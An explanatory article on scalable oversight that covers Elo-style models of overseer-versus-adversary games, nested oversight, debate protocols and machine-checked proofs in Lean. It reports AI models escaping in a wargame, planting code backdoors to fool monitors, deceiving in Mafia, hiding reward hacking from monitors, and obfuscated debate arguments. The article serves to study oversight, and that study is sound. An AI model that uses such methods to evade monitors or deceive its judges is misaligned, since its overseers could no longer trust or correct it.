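Two features of each game determine what a general gap costs the overseer in a single match. One is the adversary's slope, m. The other is the overseer's head start, h, which is its lead in the game over an adversary with the same general ability. For a general gap of Δ, in the sloping part of the curves,

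overseer's deficit in the game = m × Δ − h.

With a slope of 1 and no head start, an overseer whose general rating is 400 points lower is also 400 points behind in the game, and has a 9% chance of winning. If the slope is only 0.25, the deficit falls to 100 points and the chance rises to 36%. Giving the overseer a 300-point head start has the same effect when the slope is 1. If the slope is 0 and the adversary starts 400 points ahead, the overseer has a 9% chance whether the general gap is 50 points or 2,000.

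The wargame resembles this last case. AIs of all levels escaped often, and smarter ones were not much better at it, so the escapes are due more to the game's starting conditions than to the gap in ability between overseer and AI. Engels and colleagues suggest that all the models could think of the same broad kinds of escape plan, which may be why the smarter ones did little better.

In the code game, the adversary's slope is steeper than the overseer's, so its skill at the game rises faster with general ability. If both sides gain 100 general points, the gap in general ability stays the same, but the overseer does worse against the adversary. In Mafia, by contrast, the villagers do better when both sides improve equally in general ability.

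In the code game, the adversary's slope reflects skill at programming rather than at concealment. Stronger models were more likely to produce a working backdoor, meaning one that passed the tests and misbehaved on the chosen input, but their working backdoors were no more likely to fool a given overseer. Better programming therefore stops adding wins once nearly every backdoor works.

The game also has no penalty for rejecting good code. Under its three conditions for a successful backdoor, an overseer that called every program corrupt would never lose. The ratings therefore measure only false acceptances, and an overseer could get a high rating by being suspicious rather than skilled.

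### Overseeing in small steps

When the gap in ability between overseer and overseen is too large to manage in one step, several smaller steps may be manageable. In *nested oversight*, a trusted model supervises a slightly stronger one. If that goes well, the stronger model becomes the trusted supervisor of the next. AI companies have considered versions of this idea for supervising systems far beyond human ability. In the mathematical model, every step must succeed, so the chance of overall success is the product of the chances at each step.

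Extra steps have opposite effects. They make each gap smaller, which raises the chance of success at each step, but they also add more places to fail. When both slopes are 1 and the steps are equal, the chance of success over n steps is

(1 + 10^((Δ/n − h) / 400))^(−n).

Suppose the final system is 800 general points ahead of the first overseer, and an overseer has a head start of 400 points in the game. With one step, the overseer's deficit is 800 − 400 = 400 points. With two steps, each overseer supervises a model only 400 general points ahead of it, so the head start cancels the gap.

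| Steps | Overseer's position at each step | Chance at each step | Chance that all steps succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 points behind | 9.1% | 9.1% |
| 2 | Level | 50.0% | 25.0% |
| 3 | 133 points ahead | 68.3% | 31.9% |
| 4 | 200 points ahead | 76.0% | 33.3% |
| 5 | 240 points ahead | 79.9% | 32.6% |

Four steps are best here. They more than triple the chance of success, but the chain still fails two times out of three. As the head start grows very large, the best number of steps approaches one per 174 points of the general gap.

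If the overseer has no head start, splitting the gap into steps lowers the chance of success. For a general gap of 400 points, one step gives 9.1%, and two steps of 200 give 24% × 24%, or about 6%. The overseer starts 400 points behind the final system in the game both here and in the table's case, but nesting raises the chance to 33% in the table's case and doesn't help here. This is why Engels and colleagues reach the odd-sounding conclusion that, for a fixed deficit in the game, a *larger* general gap makes oversight easier. The larger gap means that the game favours the overseer more when the two sides are equally able, and it leaves more room for intermediate models.

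The slopes also limit how much nesting can help. Its first step replaces the final system with a weaker adversary, which helps only if the weaker adversary is worse at the game. If adversaries of all levels are equally good at it, the first overseer faces as hard a match as before, and each further step only adds risk. In the calculations for the code game, two steps were best for a middle range of gaps. At larger gaps, the stronger adversaries were better at the game than overseers of the same general ability, and a single step was best again.

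The success rates in the table of games already assume the best number of equal steps for each game, rather than a single contest. They are far below the standards that other dangerous technologies have to meet. To keep the total risk of failure over four steps to one in a thousand, an overseer would need a lead of about 1,440 points in the game at every step.

### How far to trust the numbers

The 400-point figures are extrapolations beyond the tested models. In a summary by the paper's lead researchers, the models' general ratings range from 1103, for a small Llama model, to 1377, for a version of GPT-4o, a gap of 274 points. To reach 400, Engels and colleagues extended the straight lines and assumed that neither side reached a ceiling, so the headline results leave out the plateaus in their theory.

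The Mafia figure shows how a straight line can put an overseer's chances too low. If the game opens with a night, villagers who vote by drawing lots have a 1/5 chance of picking the Mafia on the first day, and a 1/3 chance on the second if they missed. Their total chance of winning is 1/5 + 4/5 × 1/3, or about 47%. (If the game opens with a day, it is 37.5%.) The estimate for villagers who are 400 points behind is 13.5%. A very persuasive Mafia could perhaps push them that low, but the villagers could do better by ignoring the discussion and drawing lots. An overseer can often fall back on a simple rule like this to guarantee a minimum level of success, which a straight line doesn't account for.

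The experiments didn't test the nested version either. They measured single contests between pairs of models, and multiplying the probabilities for each step assumes that one step's failure doesn't affect the next. But a model that got past its overseer would then supervise its successor. The paper acknowledges that errors could compound or shrink along the chain. No people took part as overseers, so the results don't include a rating for the human who would supervise the first model.

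Chatbot Arena votes are a doubtful measure of general ability, especially in an overseer. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (Maimon, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) compared Arena ratings with scores for eight skills, derived from 60 models' results on 44 tasks. Two models with almost the same rating, 1322 and 1316, had very different strengths. Voters rewarded broad comprehension and confident recall, but the ratings were only weakly linked to factual precision and graduate-level reasoning. An overseer often needs those last two qualities, which voters may be unable to judge without checking an answer carefully. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (2025) cites further evidence that single Elo scores give style too much weight compared with correctness.

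Engels and colleagues also told the models to deceive rather than training them to do it, partly because outsiders cannot retrain many commercial models. They note that this may understate what a truly adversarial model could do. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) instead trained eight models to exploit loopholes in maths tasks, and had other models look for the cheating in their written reasoning. Larger monitors caught more of it, though a monitor with 72 billion parameters was not much better than one with 14 billion. Cheating by stronger models was harder to catch, unlike in the code game, where stronger models' working backdoors were no harder to spot.

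Because of these limits, the exact percentages deserve little weight, particularly now that the models are several generations old. The limits also make it hard to use the games to estimate the overall risk of losing control of AI. The paper proposes calculating that risk and calls it the "Compton constant", after a physicist who estimated the chance that the first nuclear test would ignite the atmosphere. In *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence*, The Guardian reported that Max Tegmark, one of the paper's four researchers, had put the chance of very advanced AI becoming an existential threat at 90%. The paper does not derive that figure, which could not be calculated from four simple games.

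The paper's structure is more useful than its percentages. It starts from one general score, but predicting a single match also requires that game's slopes and head start. A designer can also change the game. For example, in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), an extra turn of debate partly made up for a weaker judge.

### Later tests

Researchers seem to have followed up on parts of this account without rerunning the four games. Some have studied the same skills in other settings, and their results make a single scale look even less adequate.

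Costa and Vicente (2025), in *Deceive, Detect, and Disclose*, reduced Mafia to one exchange between three players. A detective knows who the Mafia is, the Mafia denies it, and a villager with no information has the deciding vote. Their formula for the Mafia's chance of winning, p, has three skills in it:

log(p / (1 − p)) = v × (m − d).

Here m is the Mafia's skill at deceiving (not a slope), d is the detective's skill at getting the truth across, and v is the villager's sensitivity to the difference. If the detective is one unit better than the Mafia, the Mafia wins 27% of the time against a villager with v = 1 and 12% of the time against one with v = 2. A villager with v = 0 is guessing. But if the Mafia is better than the detective, a more sensitive villager does worse, because the villager is responding to a misleading signal. Elo ratings cannot represent this, since a higher-rated overseer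 always has a better chance against the same opponent.

The formula predicted results well for combinations of models that Costa and Vicente had left out when fitting it, though less well where the Mafia's predicted chance of winning was high. Across 14,000 games between ten models, skill at detection did not follow general ability. Grok 3 Mini, a small and cheap model, voted correctly 85.7% of the time, while Claude Sonnet 4, a much more capable model in general, did so 50.6% of the time, which is no better than guessing. All the games used one style of prompt, and a different style might change how the models rank.

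Evidence on whether detection or deception improves faster is also mixed. Detection improved faster in the Mafia game of Engels and colleagues. *Among Us* (2025) uses a similar game about hidden impostors, with separate Elo ratings for the two skills, and its most advanced models were relatively better at deceiving than at detecting. Winning may not be a clean measure of either skill, as the code game showed. Mirakhor (2026) examines whether models win *Among Us* by deception or by other means.

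An overseer can also score low because it doesn't know where to look. *The Oversight Gap* (2026) tested nine language models as safety monitors on a task that a 20-line program could do optimally. In the easiest condition, where the sign of trouble was a plain mismatch between types of data, the models averaged 60.9%, 39.1 points short of the best possible score. More capable models did not have clearly smaller shortfalls, but a test of nine models could have detected only a large effect. Most of the shortfall disappeared when the researchers told the models what to compare.

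## When checking is easier than producing

An overseer can oversee a system more capable than itself if checking an answer takes less ability than producing one. Sudoku is the usual example. A hard puzzle may take an hour to solve, but anyone who can read digits can check a finished grid in a couple of minutes by confirming that no digit repeats in a row, column or box. Similarly, factoring 8,051 into two smaller whole numbers takes some searching, but checking that 83 × 97 = 8,051 takes one multiplication.

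### The formal claim

Complexity theory studies how the resources needed to solve a problem grow with the problem's size. An algorithm runs in *polynomial time* if the number of steps it takes grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length, such as the square or the cube. P is the class of yes-or-no questions that such an algorithm can answer. NP is the class of questions for which every "yes" has a certificate, a short piece of evidence that such an algorithm can check. "Does 8,051 have a factor between 2 and 90?" belongs to NP, and 83 is a certificate.

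Every question in P is also in NP, because a checker that can find the answer unaided needs no certificate. The conjecture that some questions in NP are not in P, written P ≠ NP, is the formal version of "checking is easier than solving" for NP problems. Most theorists believe it, but nobody had proved it as of early December 2026.

A proof that P ≠ NP would be of limited use to an overseer. It would show that some problems in NP are hard to solve, but not that a particular job, such as factoring, is among them. Nor would it show how hard it is to check answers to problems outside NP. Even within NP, short evidence is guaranteed only when the answer is yes. A completed grid shows that a sudoku has a solution, but as far as anyone knows, there may be no short evidence that a very large puzzle lacks one.

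### From puzzles to ordinary work

Alignment researchers usually rely on an informal version of the claim. Leike (2023), in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, calls it a general principle that evaluation is easier than generation. Spectators can tell who is winning a match they could never play in, and buyers can choose between smartphones they could never build. Someone who would not have found a bug in a large program can often confirm it once a model points out the line and the input that triggers it. Leike accepts exceptions such as encryption, where scrambling a message is much easier than unscrambling it. But he thinks the principle holds for alignment research, which he wants AI systems to do and people to evaluate.

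Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* places tasks on a spectrum by how hard they are to check compared with how hard they are to do. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them. Inventing a diet ("Eat only bison and broccoli") takes seconds, but finding out whether it is healthy takes years. Preparation can make a task easier to check. An answer key makes a competition problem trivial to check, and a thorough set of tests does the same for some programs. An overseer can use the key or the tests without much skill, even if preparing them took a lot.

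Wei's "verifier's law" holds that the easier a task is to check, the easier it is to train AI to do it. If that is right, AI systems will tend to get furthest ahead of people on tasks where people can still check them, which is good for oversight. But developers would also have the least control over quality where checking is hard.

### Wentworth's objection

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, thinks the comparison with NP proves very little. NP contains only problems whose answers are easy to check, so P ≠ NP would show only that checking is easier than solving for those problems. He gives an example in which checking is harder than solving, involving programs that halt, meaning that they eventually stop.

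1. Producing a program that halts is trivial. One instruction that prints "hello" is enough.
2. Checking means taking whatever program someone hands over and deciding whether it halts.
3. No method can do this correctly for every program, as Alan Turing proved in 1936. Running the program settles the matter if it stops, but a program that is still going after a year might stop tomorrow or never.
4. So for this property, producing an example is trivial and checking is impossible in general.

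Wentworth (2024), in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, extends the point to ordinary purchases. He expects that if he thoroughly researched a random possession, such as his refrigerator or his chair, he would find a flaw that he would gladly have paid to fix. Buyers don't notice such flaws, so manufacturers have little reason to correct them. A badly placed screen, for example, makes people hold their necks at an awkward angle without realising it, and they may not know why their necks later hurt.

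Wentworth makes a similar argument about code from a contractor. The customer can see that an app runs, but cannot easily tell whether it has security holes. Software for proving programs correct needs an exact statement of what the customer wants, and writing one can take as much work as writing the code. He expects the same trouble when people delegate alignment research to AI, because they don't fully understand what they want or what to look out for.

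### Sending work back

Part of the disagreement is about what "checking is easier than producing" means. Commenters on Wentworth's essay pointed out that checking can be the easier task and still be hard. A buyer who overlooks a refrigerator's faults would do far worse at building one. Another commenter observed that theorems about NP don't apply to choosing the best refrigerator, because it isn't a formal problem. Nobody can write down the criterion, so unlimited computing power wouldn't help.

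These replies defend the slogan, but they don't help the overseer much. An overseer still has to be skilled enough to do the check, even if producing the work would have been harder.

Wentworth was disputing the optimism of Paul Christiano, though a commenter familiar with Christiano's views said that the essay overstates them and that Christiano considers it hard to verify whether someone is good at their job. Christiano argues in reply that an overseer doesn't have to judge everything a system could submit. Suppose someone asks for a program that halts and receives one that searches for a contradiction in the axioms of arithmetic. They can send it back and insist on a program with no loops or recursion, which is certain to halt, or on one that comes with a proof that it halts. Similarly, a product of two primes is easy to make and hard to recognise, but whoever made it can hand over the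 primes. The drawback of this policy is that the overseer also rejects good work that it cannot follow.

Wentworth replies that a hostile system searches for whatever the overseer wrongly accepts, so sending work back gives it another try. If a checker wrongly accepts 2% of bad programs and a system submits 50 different bad programs, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%, assuming the checker's mistakes are independent. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that optimisation pressure alone, without any intent to harm, concentrates an AI agent's mistakes among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch.

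Christiano accepted that an attacker can hide a flaw in one place while a defender has to search everywhere. But he pointed out that a correct claim to have found a security hole is usually easy to check, so a second AI system can do the searching. He had looked at entries from a contest for writing innocent-looking malicious code, and found that laypeople could recognise the tricks fairly quickly once someone pointed them out. Wentworth answered that if people couldn't recognise some flaws even when shown them, they would mostly fail to notice those cases too. In response, Christiano looked at fields where claims can be settled by something other than argument. For example, someone who finds a security hole can demonstrate it by breaking into the system, even if nobody can follow the explanation.

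Christiano's approach works where the overseer can insist on work in a checkable form, can reject what it doesn't understand without serious loss, and can get short evidence of any flaw. Wentworth's pessimism is justified where the overseer needs to know that there are no flaws, cannot say exactly what it wants, or would discover a mistake only after the damage was done. Wentworth adds that, for catastrophic risks, one property that is both essential and hard to check is enough to make delegation unsafe, and he suggests strategic deception as a candidate.

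The claim that nothing is wrong is the hardest to support with a certificate. If a critic looks for flaws and finds none, this should reassure the overseer only if the critic would have found any that existed.

### Asking questions of a stronger party

An overseer can also learn more by asking questions than by reading a finished answer. Suppose a colour-blind man doubts that two balls, one red and one green, differ, and a friend who can see the colours wants to convince him. The man holds the balls behind his back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, then shows them again and asks his friend whether he swapped them. They repeat this 20 times. If the balls looked identical to the friend too, the friend would guess right only half the time, and the chance of 20 correct answers in a row would be less than one in a million. So if the friend gets all 20 right, the man can be confident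 that the balls differ, even though he can't see the difference.

This is an *interactive proof*, in which a powerful but untrusted prover tries to convince a weak verifier. A good protocol is complete, meaning that an honest prover can convince the verifier of a true statement, and sound, meaning that no prover, however clever, has more than a small chance of convincing the verifier of a false one. Adi Shamir proved in 1992 that a polynomial-time verifier can check the answer to any problem in PSPACE this way. PSPACE is the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and unlimited time, and it includes perfect play in a version of Go with a limit on the number of moves.

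This result doesn't carry over directly to overseeing AI. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) explains that it requires an exact mathematical description of the whole computation. But whether a contract clause is fair depends on human judgment, for which there is no formula. Theorists treat such judgment as a black box, which returns answers but not the steps that led to them, and the general theorem is false for computations that consult a black box.

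In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) get round this problem by having a second AI argue against the first. In one example, Alice recommends Alaska for a holiday and Bob recommends Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The exchange continues until one side has no answer, and the judge never has to consider every possible destination.

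In symbols, let H = 1 mean that the judge says yes to a question q after hearing the arguments. A single adviser lets the judge settle questions of the form

there is an x such that H(q, x) = 1,

which is NP again, with x as the certificate. An opponent extends this to

there is an x such that, for every y, H(q, x, y) = 1.

Alice now wins only if no reply y defeats her claim. "No attack on this program works" is a claim about every possible attack, so debate can in principle handle the kind of statement for which certificates fail. A debate can also have more exchanges, and with polynomially many, a polynomial-time judge can settle every problem in PSPACE, provided both sides play optimally. This result still holds when some steps are human judgments.

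### Settling a calculation at one disputed step

A smaller version of another example from Irving and colleagues shows how little the judge may have to do. Alice claims there are 173 prime numbers between 1 and 1,024. Bob knows there are 172. The judge can add and divide but doesn't have time to test a thousand numbers.

Alice has to split the range in half and give a count for each half. She says 97 for the lower half, which is correct, and 76 for the upper half, which is one too many. The judge confirms that 97 + 76 = 173. Since the total is wrong, at least one of the two counts must be wrong, and Bob says which one. Alice then splits that half, and so on.

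| Range that Bob disputes | Alice's count of primes | True count |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1,024 | 173 | 172 |
| 513 to 1,024 | 76 | 75 |
| 769 to 1,024 | 38 | 37 |
| 897 to 1,024 | 19 | 18 |
| 961 to 1,024 | 11 | 10 |
| 993 to 1,024 | 6 | 5 |
| 993 to 1,008 | 2 | 1 |
| 1,001 to 1,008 | 1 | 0 |
| 1,001 to 1,004 | 1 | 0 |
| 1,001 to 1,002 | 1 | 0 |
| 1,001 | 1 | 0 |

After ten splits, Alice is claiming that 1,001 is prime. Bob says it is 7 × 143, the judge multiplies, and Alice loses. The judge has done ten additions and one multiplication. A range of about a billion numbers would take only 30 splits. If Alice had told the truth at the start, Bob could not have won, because every path would have ended in a true statement.

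The judge can get by with so little skill only because Bob knows the right count for every range. If Bob disputed the wrong half, the argument would end at a true statement and Alice would win with a false total. For very long ranges, neither debater could work out the counts in practice, but the 2018 theorem assumes both have unlimited computing power.

In the simplest protocol in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023), one debater writes out every step of its reasoning, the other disputes one step, and the judge examines only that step. The honest debater needs to do little more work than solving the problem takes, even if the dishonest one has unlimited computing power. The number of human judgments doesn't grow with the length of the argument.

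The drawback is that Alice has to write out a complete argument in steps a person could check. An AI system may reach its answer through shortcuts learned in training, and spelling these out for a person could take far too long. Splitting the argument repeatedly, as in the prime-counting example, avoids writing it all out, but Bob then has to find the bad half.

### Flaws that nobody can locate

Bob may be unable to do this even when he knows that Alice is wrong. Suppose she claims that a 617-digit number, which is the product of two large primes, has no factors other than 1 and itself. She splits the possible factors into two ranges and claims that neither range contains a factor. Quick tests can show that a number isn't prime without finding its factors, so Bob knows that one of her claims is false. But to find out which, he would have to start factoring the number, and nobody knows a fast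 way to do that. If he guesses each time, he will almost certainly pick a true claim at some point, and Alice will win.

Barnes and Christiano (2020) call this an *obfuscated argument* in *Debate update*. They found the problem in debates between people about physics questions, where dishonest debaters could apparently build such arguments for every question being studied. A dishonest debater supports a doubtful answer with a claim that is probably true if the answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if it is wrong, then adds more claims of the same kind. If the answer is wrong, ten such independent claims have only about a 1 in 1,000 chance of all being true. But neither debater, including the dishonest one, knows which claims are false.

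The judge can't side with Bob just because he says there must be a mistake somewhere. A dishonest Bob could say the same about any long, correct argument. Checking steps at random doesn't help much either. If an argument has 1,000 steps and one is wrong, checking 20 finds it 2% of the time. Random checks work much better when the conclusion still holds despite a few mistakes. If the conclusion is false only when at least 10% of the steps are wrong, 20 random checks will catch a false conclusion at least about 88% of the time.

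Barnes and Christiano conclude that debate may only be able to verify arguments that are small enough to search for flaws, or robust enough that a few flaws would not make them wrong. This excludes a lot of expertise, because an expert may be justifiably 90% confident from long experience but unable to lay out the reasons in steps a layperson could check.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes a newer protocol that changes who has to find the flaw. Alice still breaks her claim into smaller ones, but Bob only estimates how likely each one is to be true. Alice then picks a claim and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low. The debate moves to that claim, and in the last round the protocol compares Bob's estimate with a human judgment. Alice scores in proportion to Bob's error, but only if she named the right direction.

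Suppose Alice divides the possible factors of the large number into ten ranges, exactly one of which contains a factor, and neither side knows which. Bob gives each claim of "no factor here" a 90% chance of being true. Whichever claim Alice picks is probably true, so Bob's estimate is off by only ten percentage points. Another similar split reduces the error to about one point, so Alice gains almost nothing from hiding the flaw. Bob's estimates also imply that one of the ten claims is false, which is enough to refute her overall claim. The paper proves that Bob can always find estimates that are good enough on average, using not much more computing power than Alice, as long as she makes only a few claims per round.

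The protocol leads to fewer false acceptances but more false rejections, because Bob can defeat some correct arguments by being slightly doubtful about many steps. An honest Alice can count on winning only if her argument is *stable*. An argument is stable, for a given number ρ, if its conclusion has at most a probability ρ × ε of being wrong whenever each smaller claim has at most a probability ε of being wrong. Suppose that 12 of 18 studies find that a drug works. At least three of the 12 would have to be wrong for the majority to disappear, so ρ = 12/3 = 4. If each study has a 1% chance of error, the conclusion that most studies favour the drug is wrong at most 4% of the time. A chain of 100 steps that all have to be right has ρ = 100, so the same 1% could make the conclusion wrong every time.

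The first version of the proof had an error in its definition of stability that undermined the main theorem. Three researchers who later joined as co-authors found and fixed it.

Chen and colleagues use a similar condition to do without the opponent. They are wary of debate because it assumes two AI systems of equal ability, one of which tells the truth. They show that with a single prover, the overseer can spot-check the human judgments that go into a computation, as long as changing a small share of them wouldn't change the result. They consider this requirement natural because people make mistakes anyway. If the result depends on every judgment, no protocol can in general spare the overseer from checking them all.

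### What the theorems assume about the judge

In all of these results, the judge can be much weaker than the debaters but must still judge the small steps correctly. Irving and colleagues imagine a debate about a proof thousands of pages long, in a field of mathematics that the judge has never studied. The dispute narrows to whether one sentence follows from three others, all full of unfamiliar terms. A person with basic logic could perhaps decide that without knowing what the terms mean. Whether people can do so reliably is an empirical question, and debate experiments provide evidence on it.

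*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* allows for a human verifier who makes mistakes, and its formulas show how much those mistakes weaken the guarantees. Suppose that each check, done correctly, has a 50% chance of exposing a false claim, and that the verifier wants to accept false claims less than 5% of the time. A verifier who does 99% of checks correctly needs five checks, and will accept a true claim at least 95% of the time if the AI system answers every question adequately. A verifier who does 90% correctly needs six, and the guaranteed acceptance rate for true claims falls to 53%. More checks would lower it further. The verifier must therefore be highly reliable on each check, but the reliability required doesn't depend on how intelligent the AI system is.

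The debate theorems also assume that the judge applies a fixed standard. The 2023 protocol lets raters disagree, for example about whether a study of caffeine and learning has a serious flaw, and Alice has to predict the proportion who will say it does. But that proportion must not depend on who is arguing or how they put it. The theorems also treat the judge's standard as the definition of a correct answer, so they offer no protection if the standard is bad.

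Finally, the judge's errors must not be systematic. A majority vote among several judges corrects most random errors, but not a misconception they all share. In 2023, Brown-Cohen and colleagues left open whether debate could work with a judge who is consistently wrong about some questions. Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, still describes such errors as a weak point and suggests ways to partly compensate for them.

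The prime-counting debate shows why the judge's mistakes matter so much. Many people would wrongly guess that 1,001 is prime. A judge who was sure of it and distrusted Bob's multiplication would have ruled for Alice after ten fair rounds. Alice needs only one number that the judge gets wrong, because she chooses where to put the lie.

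## Machine-checked proofs and the problem of stating what is wanted

The theorems about debate assume a judge who gets every small step right, which people can't guarantee. In mathematics, a program can take the judge's place. A *proof assistant* is software that checks proofs written in a formal language, and in 2026 proof assistants accepted AI-written proofs that no person had yet understood. The part that checks proofs could not find even an easy one, but it reliably rejects wrong proofs from AI systems that solve problems no mathematician had solved.

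### How a proof assistant works

Lean, the proof assistant used in all the mathematical cases below, treats a statement as a type and a proof as a piece of data of that type. In ordinary programming, a type is a label such as "whole number" or "text", and the computer rejects an attempt to divide text by two. In Lean, "7 is prime" is also a type, and only a valid proof that 7 is prime has that type. *Lecture 6 — Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean* summarizes this idea as "proofs are objects a machine can check".

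The treatment of "if" shows how this works.

1. A proof of "if A, then B" is a function f that turns any proof of A into a proof of B.
2. Anyone who has f and a proof a of A can write f(a), which is a proof of B.
3. If they write f(c) instead, where c proves some other statement C, the types don't match and Lean rejects it.

A long proof consists of a huge number of such pieces. The *kernel*, a small program with a fixed list of rules, checks that they fit together. An AI system can find its proof by analogy, guesswork or luck, because the kernel checks only the finished proof.

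The guarantee depends on the kernel being correct, and Lean's developers described a bug in theirs in August 2026. An overseer can reduce this risk by checking the proof with a second kernel that other people wrote. An AI system could also cheat by adding its conclusion as a new axiom. Comparator, a tool on Lean's package index Reservoir, prevents this. It takes one file containing the statement, with a placeholder for the proof, and another containing the AI system's proof. Comparator accepts the proof only if it establishes exactly that statement from permitted axioms, normally Lean's three standard ones.

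### The proofs of 2026

Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. *AI software completes a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem* (Bailey, 2026) recounts that Andrew Wiles's first proof, from 1993, contained an error. Mathematicians needed months to check the corrected 129-page version. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes how the company's model Claude, working largely on its own, wrote a complete formal proof in 11 days. The proof has 13 million lines and 29,500 intermediate theorems.

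Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, had been formalising a newer proof of the theorem himself. In Xena's *FLT* (2026), a post on his blog, he identifies Claude's route as a 1995 account of Wiles's original argument. He writes in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) that his own computer ran out of memory when he tried to check the code. Anthropic then gave him access to a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. He needed a more powerful computer to oversee this proof, but he did not need to be better at mathematics than Claude.

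The classification of finite simple groups is a much longer proof. A group is a collection of transformations, such as the 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same, and the finite simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups. In more than 500 articles totalling some 15,000 pages, about 100 mathematicians proved that their list of these building blocks was complete. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that the company's staff directed dozens of AI agents for 24 days to produce a formal version of 43.1 million lines. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, reports that Lean's kernel checked every logical step.

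The work exposed errors in the published articles. Most were minor, such as wrong table entries, but 34 departures from the published record were more substantial. The most serious concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem, a key part of the classification. 虎嗅网's *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026), a Chinese news report, says that a claim in a 1986 argument fails for PSL₂(49), a group with 58,800 elements. Cook (2026) points out in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* that the theorem is true even though the published proof was wrong. Axiom proved a new result to close the gap. Specialists had missed the error for 40 years, and the kernel is far better than the people it replaces at checking every step without exception.

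Those two projects formalised theorems that people had already proved. OpenAI's October 2026 collection contained new results. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) counts 722 papers in it, on 372 open problems. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* states that many, but not all, of the proofs have Lean versions.

One of the new results is a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns puzzles where each rule links two unknowns and each value of one allows exactly one value of the other. In some puzzles, one choice of values satisfies nearly all the rules, and in others every choice breaks nearly all of them. The conjecture is that telling the two kinds apart is NP-hard, so no efficient method can do it unless P = NP.

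Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* the next day that the proof had a Lean certificate, but that apparently no human had understood it, and that the same was true of almost all the other proofs. His wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had worked on the conjecture for years. She found the paper impossible to read without AI help and called its central construction "alien craziness".

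*OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a guide to part of the release, puts a Lean badge on each family of papers that has a formalisation. The Unique Games family also includes direct proofs about several other problems, so the badge alone doesn't show which of its papers Lean has checked.

The formal part is easier to state precisely for matrix multiplication. Multiplying two n-by-n tables of numbers takes about n^ω operations, and OpenAI's 111-page paper of November proves that the exponent ω is exactly 9/4. Maier (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, compares the paper with its Lean statement. The statement covers programs made of a fixed list of additions, subtractions and multiplications, and counts each as one operation. For these programs, the theorem is that ω = 9/4 over every field, meaning every number system with the usual rules of arithmetic,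 such as the fractions.

The paper's main theorem also allows division, which the Lean statement leaves out. This gap is small, because Volker Strassen showed in 1973 that allowing division doesn't change the exponent over infinite fields. The paper also gives a minimum for each size of table, n^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions, or 15,812 for n = 100. The Lean theorem doesn't include that bound, and the exponent doesn't provide it, since an exponent describes only how the number of operations grows with the size of the table.

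Go Check Yourself, an independent group, rebuilt the Lean code and ran its 95,910 declarations (definitions, theorems and the like) through two kernels, both of which accepted them (*GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge*, 2026).

A kernel doesn't show which declarations are important. While working toward the exponent, OpenAI's model proved that any circuit for testing whether all items on a list are different must grow faster than the list does. This settled a question from the 1970s, but nobody at OpenAI noticed until two outside mathematicians read the proof, according to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI's AI Quietly Solved a 1970s Maths Problem*.

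### What people still have to check

Lean either accepts or rejects a proof, so no one has to trust the model that wrote it. But a mathematician still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem (SiliconANGLE, 2026) and judge whether the result matters.

Buzzard shows on Xena how easily a statement can go wrong. His example looks like Fermat's Last Theorem:

for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n ≥ 3, then aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ.

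In Lean, the natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. No proof of it could pass the checker, and anyone trying to prove it would soon find the mistake.

A mistake that makes the statement too easy is more dangerous. Suppose the author excludes zero and also adds the condition a < c. The condition is harmless, since c is larger than a in any solution, but the author types it the wrong way round:

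for all positive whole numbers a, b, c and n, if n ≥ 3 and c < a, then aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ.

This has a one-line proof. If c < a, then cⁿ < aⁿ, which is less than aⁿ + bⁿ. Every step is correct, so Lean would accept the proof, and the file could still have "FermatsLastTheorem" as its title even though the result is worthless.

A successful proof shows that a statement isn't accidentally false, but the statement may still be weaker than intended. This matters for the classification of simple groups, whose formal statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-generated library. As of mid-November, Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the 26 exceptional cases in the classification. He considers Axiom's proof by far the strongest evidence that the statement is right. If the library had defined one of those groups wrongly, the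 real group would probably be missing from the theorem's list, and the theorem would be false and unprovable. But if a definition were so loose that it let in groups of every kind, the theorem would be easier to prove.

Of the 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, Xena counts about 38 where the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. For example, one paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary. OpenAI had not claimed otherwise, but someone who saw only that the paper came with Lean code could easily be misled.

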